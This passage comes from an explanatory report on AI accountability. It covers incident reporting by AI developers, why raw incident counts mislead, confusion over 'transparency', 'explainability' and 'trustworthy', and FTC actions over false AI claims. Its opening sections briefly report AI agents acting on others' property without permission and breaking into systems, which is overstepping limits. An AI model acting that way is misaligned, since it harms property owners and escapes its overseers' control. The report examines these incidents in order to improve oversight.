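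Neither incident clearly triggered a duty in the table of laws above. Nobody died or suffered physical injury, so California's rule did not apply, and both events took place outside the EU. Even within the EU, the false tip would not easily fit the EU code's list of harms. A developer that reports only what these laws require could have reported neither incident. Its own plan should therefore set a lower threshold and require it to tell the owner within days if its system has acted on someone else's property without permission.

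### What an incident count measures

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents they had had and where the EU was affected. The answers will be hard to compare because a company can report only the incidents it has found, and may not report all of those.

Imagine two developers whose agents do the same amount of work:

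| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 60 |
| Share the developer finds | 80% | 25% |
| Incidents found | 16 | 15 |
| Share of those it reports | 100% | One third |
| Incidents reported | 16 | 5 |

Developer A reports three times as many incidents as Developer B but has caused only a third as many. A reader who saw only the last row would wrongly choose Developer B.

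The share of incidents a company finds can change quickly. When Anthropic checked transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed, its count rose from three to four, though its models had done no further harm. A retrospective review like OpenAI's can also produce many reports in one month about events from several earlier months, so a chart of incidents should use the date each event happened, not the date it was announced.

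A company may report more incidents because it is more open, because its systems are more widely used, or because they are more dangerous, so a high count isn't necessarily a good sign. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs to know how many tasks the systems performed, how many of the logs the company searched, and what it counted as an incident. Severity matters too, since one break-in at a hospital is worse than 50 unwanted form submissions.

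A company can use incidents found by outsiders to estimate how many its own search missed. Suppose the company finds 20 incidents in a year, and journalists, customers and researchers find ten, of which five are also on the company's list. The company found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it also found about half of all incidents, there were about 40 in total. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but obvious incidents are easier for everyone to find, so the true total is probably higher. Signatories of the EU code agree to help collect outsiders' findings by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by telling users and other companies how to report an incident.

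Public reactions also affect incident counts. If a company gets worse publicity for an incident it discloses than a rival gets for one it hides, both learn to search less for incidents. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This removes one legal reason not to report, but it doesn't remove the fear of bad publicity.

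Officials in Australia and Philadelphia were angry about how long the companies had taken. Their complaints suggest that delay is a better target for criticism, since a company can reduce it by searching and calling sooner. If buyers and regulators penalise delay and concealment more than the number of reports, companies have less reason to keep that number low.

Regulators also need a way to find out what a company has left out. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups and others argue that the EU's most demanding rules depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. An inspector could check a company's list of incidents by independently searching a random sample of an agent's logs and comparing the results with the list.

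## Judging an organisation's claims

A buyer who reads that a product is "transparent" or "trustworthy" may not know what would count as proof, and the writer may not know either. By contrast, an inspector checking a company's list of incidents knows what should be on it.

### How people in organisations use the words

Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people who develop or use large language models at ten private organisations. The participants included engineers, designers, product managers and legal staff. The interviewers first asked about each person's work and worries about harm, and raised explainability and transparency only later. Most participants used "transparency", "explainability" or "accountability" loosely, and separated the meanings only when prompted. One participant argued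 that making a system transparent necessarily makes its outputs fair. But a city that published its model's unequal error rates would make the model more transparent without making its outputs fair.

Prompting worked, which is encouraging for anyone checking an organisation's claims because it suggests that many people can tell the requirements apart once someone asks. But Balayn and colleagues don't report how many people they mean by "most", and they recruited through their own professional network, so the share may differ elsewhere. In their interviews, people brought up decisions about a model's design 53% of the time and the reasons for its outputs 47% of the time, but its limits only 22% of the time and measures of fairness 2% of the time.

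Specialists don't agree on the terms either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining language technology, and seven of them treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. Confusing those two words does limited harm, since both concern understanding a model. The motives are more troubling, because most of those interviewed wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs and win users' trust. One described the aim as "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". Yet 11 of the 15 found the methods they used insufficient for their goals. A client reassured by such an explanation trusts the system more without having better evidence about it.

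Companies' written principles have a similar slant. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the published AI guidelines of 16 organisations, most of them Finnish. Fourteen had guidelines on transparency, and 13 of those treated explainability as part of it. Ten gave reasons for being transparent, and the most common reason, given by five, was to build or keep users' trust. Only three of the 16 included reliability. Guidelines don't necessarily reflect practice, as the researchers acknowledge, so a company that never mentions reliability may still test every model.

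### Who gets to see the explanations

An organisation may produce explanations that its customers never see. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 30 of those people described how their organisations used explanations. The main readers were the engineers who had built the models and wanted to debug them. The explanations went to engineers in five of the eight deployments the paper lists, and to loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators in the other three.

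One of the organisations helped financial institutions explain their credit models. It calculated Shapley values, which divide a score among the model's inputs, and risk analysts reviewed them before a model went into use. Loan officers could also see the values, but borrowers could not. Such a lender can truthfully say that its model is explainable even though it gives refused applicants no explanation.

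Many of the organisations also judged an explanation by how well it matched an expert's intuition. This favours plausible explanations over ones that are faithful to the model, because an engineer who sees a strange but accurate explanation may conclude that the explanation is wrong. These interviews predate the spread of large language models, so more customers probably get explanations now, but those explanations may not be true.

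### Definitions from IBM and TCS

Companies that sell AI publish their own definitions of these requirements, often defining one in terms of another. *What is trustworthy AI?* (Gomstyn, Jonker and McGrath, 2024) is IBM's general introduction to the subject, and IBM's *Explainability* is guidance for designers. TCS, the Indian IT services company, illustrates its definition with a model that predicts medical insurance premiums.

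| Company's wording | What it defines or describes | What it uses to do so |
|---|---|---|
| IBM: trustworthy systems are "explainable, fair, interpretable, robust, transparent, safe and secure" | Trustworthiness | Explainability and transparency, among others |
| IBM: "Interpretability is about transparency" | Explainability | Transparency |
| IBM's design guidance: users should always know that they are dealing with an AI | Explainability | Transparency |
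| TCS: trustworthy AI "must be explainable, unbiased, transparent, reproducible, and sustainable" | Trustworthiness | Explainability and transparency, among others |
| TCS: advising a customer to lose weight for a lower premium "highlights the transparency of the decision system" | Transparency | Explainability |

TCS's definition of trustworthy AI doesn't require the system to be accurate. An insurer that set each premium by the last digit of the customer's policy number, and published the rule, would satisfy all five adjectives in the definition. Elsewhere on the page, TCS recommends publishing how a model performs under different conditions, but a contract that copies only the definition will omit that recommendation.

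IBM's list is better because it includes robustness and the same page defines reliability separately. But Gomstyn and colleagues cite a sepsis model, evidently Epic's, that missed more than two-thirds of cases, and then write that achieving trustworthy AI "means shedding light inside the metaphorical AI black box". Epic's first model missed those cases even though it was already easy to follow.

A buyer may also need to ask which definition a salesperson is using. IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI* lists five areas (transparency, explainability, fairness, robustness and privacy), whereas the introduction has seven adjectives. Google arranged the terms differently again. Its principles promised "relevant explanations" in the context of accountability, according to *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023). Loose definitions don't prove bad practice, though, since IBM had the highest score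 in the transparency index.

### Where the confusion comes from

The best-documented cause of the confusion is the use of the same word for different requirements. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, found transparency in 73 of them. The word covered explaining a model, interpreting it, and disclosing anything from source code to investments in AI. Researchers blur the terms too. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) states that when an AI system can be explained, "it is transparent, and therefore, the model is trusted".

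Some evidence suggests that such wording affects how people think. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), interviewers asked designers and developers about a single principle called "transparency and explainability", and most talked about explaining decisions. An organisation that adopts a joint principle may therefore work on only half of it. NUS's *Transparency and explainability for AI* (2026), a report from a roundtable in Singapore, separates the two so that readers can identify the problems and solutions of each.

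Vocabulary is only part of the problem, because some people have never come across the terms. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a study at Geneva University Hospitals in which 13 of 29 participants had never encountered the idea of AI transparency, yet 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important. At least nine people therefore gave that rating to something they had only just heard of. The participants then learned what explainability can and cannot do, but this made no meaningful difference to what they asked for. Their demands depended on the consequences for patients and the wish for human oversight. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a glossary or a training course won't be enough.

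Divided responsibilities are another reasonably well-supported explanation for the confusion. In the interviews by Balayn and colleagues, developers and quality assessors wanted technical details, while designers and product managers wanted to give customers information, partly to win their support. Some researchers knew only about technical explanation methods and debates over open source. One quality team needed to know who the end users were to test for social biases, but could not find out from its position in the supply chain. Each of these people may use the words sensibly for their own job. But a false claim could arise if an engineer reports that "the model is explainable", meaning that she can debug it, and a colleague in sales repeats this to customers. This is plausible, but none of these studies traced a claim as it passed between colleagues.

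The evidence about tools sold as solutions is weaker. IBM's policy page on its AI principles names a toolkit, AI Explainability 360, directly below its text on explainability, but IBM also asks there for documentation such as error analysis, which a method for explaining outputs doesn't supply. One organisation in the study of deployed explanations found that its clients wanted an "explainability score", so it developed one. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop with 33 participants, one of whom said that data scientists know about explainable machine learning "but are clueless about how to use" it. There is clearly a market for such tools, but that doesn't mean buyers mistake owning one for meeting a requirement.

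The marketing motive is well documented, since both the Finnish guidelines and the language specialists put winning trust first, but the evidence that marketing causes confusion is anecdotal. A research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and in some organisations it became a box to tick. A study comparing a company's internal test reports with its sales pages would reveal much more.

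### Checking a claim in four steps

A checker doesn't have to know the cause of the confusion to find out whether a claim holds:

1. Identify the requirement behind each word of the claim, and who is supposed to benefit.
2. Ask for the evidence proper to that requirement.
3. Ask who can verify the evidence, and what access they had.
4. Write down what is missing.

Balasubramaniam and colleagues offer a useful template for the first step. It turns "our AI is explainable" into a sentence that states who receives an explanation, of what aspect of which system, from whom, and in what situation. Organisations rarely fill in all of these. Only two of the 16 in their study said who or what would explain, and one of those suggested developing AI that explains itself. The template doesn't cover whether the explanation is true, so a checker has to add that.

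The next two steps depend on the requirement:

| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | Who can verify it | What organisations may offer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Error counts from recent cases like the user's own, for each group, with the conditions of the test | An independent tester who chooses the cases and runs the system | A survey of users' confidence, or a list of factors that look sensible |
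| Explainability | Explanations that real recipients got, and tests of whether they match the model | Someone who can alter cases and run them again | A well-written sample, or a screen that only engineers see |
| Transparency | The published document, its date, its intended readers and a list of what it omits | The intended readers, and an auditor for anything confidential | The model's weights, or a high score for disclosure |

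In the last step, if a supplier has sent no error counts, the checker should record "no error counts supplied" rather than "inaccurate", because the model may still be accurate. The supplier can respond to this by sending the counts.

### A lender's sentence

A hypothetical lender advertises, "Our credit AI is transparent and explainable, so customers can trust it." When a consumer group asks for evidence, the lender sends a link to a web page, a screenshot of feature attributions, and a survey in which 82% of customers said they trusted the company.

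The web page partly supports the "transparent" claim. It discloses that a model scores applicants and lists the data the model uses, and anyone can check that the page exists and is readable. It omits a date, the model's error rates, and whether a loan officer may overrule the score.

The claim that the model is "explainable" holds only for staff. Loan officers see the attributions, but refused applicants get a letter with a reason that an employee picks from a standard list. The group asks for 200 refusal letters and the attributions for the same applicants. In 80 of the letters, the reason given is not the input that lowered the score most according to the attributions, so those applicants may spend months fixing the wrong problem. The attributions would still need testing against the model.

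The rest of the sentence, "so customers can trust it", presents trustworthiness as a consequence of explainability and transparency. It doesn't follow from either, and the survey shows only that customers do trust the lender. The group also has to ask what customers rely on the model for. The lender relies on it to avoid losses, but an applicant relies on it not to refuse her wrongly, and the evidence can show that it does one well and the other badly.

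Suppose 800 of every 1,000 applicants would repay. The lender approves 400, and 388 of them repay, so it can report that its customers repay 97% of its loans. But 412 of the 600 people it refused would also have repaid, which means the model rejected more than half of the reliable applicants. With a stricter threshold, the lender might report a higher repayment rate while refusing even more of them. The 412 don't show up in the lender's repayment records. To estimate their number, the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approved 100, it should expect about 69 to repay.

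The lender could then replace its slogan with something a customer can check: "A model helps us decide on loans. If we refuse you, our letter will give the reasons that counted most in your case. In a trial last year, 69 of 100 people we would normally have refused repaid their loans." The lender is unlikely to volunteer the trial result, so the group has to ask for it.

### Two companies that could not support their claims

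The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can take action against companies that make false claims about their AI. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company's website promised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The company also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

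NIST, which runs public tests of facial recognition, had tested IntelliVision's algorithms. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and they did not rank in the top 100 on one standard measure. The FTC alleged that the company had no testing of its own to support its claims about accuracy and bias, and that it had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people and variants generated from those images. The company had offered a description of the training data on its website as evidence that the software was unbiased, but even an accurate description could not have replaced error counts.

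In January 2025, the FTC finalised an order that bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance for different groups. The company may claim accuracy or lack of bias only if it has competent and reliable testing.

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a text was written by a person or an AI, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that the model could classify only academic writing effectively, although the company claimed to have developed it using blog posts and Wikipedia entries as well. Under the final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, Workado must have evidence for any claim about effectiveness when it makes the claim, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance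 for four years. Both companies settled, so no court has tested the FTC's allegations.

A claim to be "transparent" is harder to disprove than a claim about accuracy, but vagueness may not protect a company. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) agreed with the IntelliVision complaint but declined to settle what "bias" means. He wrote that it might mean unequal error rates, or depend on the developers' intentions or how carefully they worked. IntelliVision had not told customers which meaning it intended, so it had to be able to support every reasonable one. By the same reasoning, an American finance company that calls its model "explainable" should be able to show that customers it refuses will learn why, since that is one reasonable meaning of the word. If the company also says that "customers can trust it", it might defend that claim as ordinary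 sales talk.

Ferguson now chairs the FTC, which has narrowed its approach to AI. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the agency set aside an order against Rytr in December 2025. People could have used Rytr's writing tool to produce fake reviews, but the FTC reasoned that possible misuse by customers did not make the company's conduct deceptive. The agency still pursues companies that misrepresent what their AI can do. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a wrong output is not in itself deceptive, but a company may deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are.

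### Honest confusion and deception

Some false claims can't come from a misunderstanding. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms advertised a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from people's smart devices and target advertisements based on them. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. Even a loose use of the word "listening" doesn't cover reselling email lists. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports that the firms agreed to pay close to $1 million and that, according to the FTC, they would have broken the law even if the service had worked.

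The invented lender is at the other extreme. Its marketing staff could have read definitions like those of IBM and TCS, heard from the engineers that the model is explainable, and so believed every word of their sentence.

It is harder to tell whether IntelliVision's claim about bias was an honest mistake. Its staff may at first have thought that varied training data would remove bias. But the company submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, NIST published the results, and the claim stayed on the website until early 2024. The longer a company repeats a claim after it has access to contrary evidence, the less likely it is to be merely confused. Workado's figure could have been an honest mistake if someone measured 98% on academic texts and a colleague dropped the qualification, but the FTC didn't explain in its announcements how the company got the number.

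The distinction makes little practical difference to customers, who suffer the same loss either way, and it does not necessarily excuse the company. Ferguson cites a 1984 FTC policy under which a seller is liable if reasonable consumers could take its words in more than one way and one of those meanings is false.

Whether the organisation was confused does matter for deciding what to do next. A checker who suspects confusion can send the organisation a list of what is missing and a proposed correction, and ask what evidence it had when it made the claim. If the lender rewrites its advertisement and starts putting the model's real reasons in its letters, it was probably confused. If it keeps the slogan after seeing the 80 letters with the wrong reason, the consumer group should take the file to a regulator.
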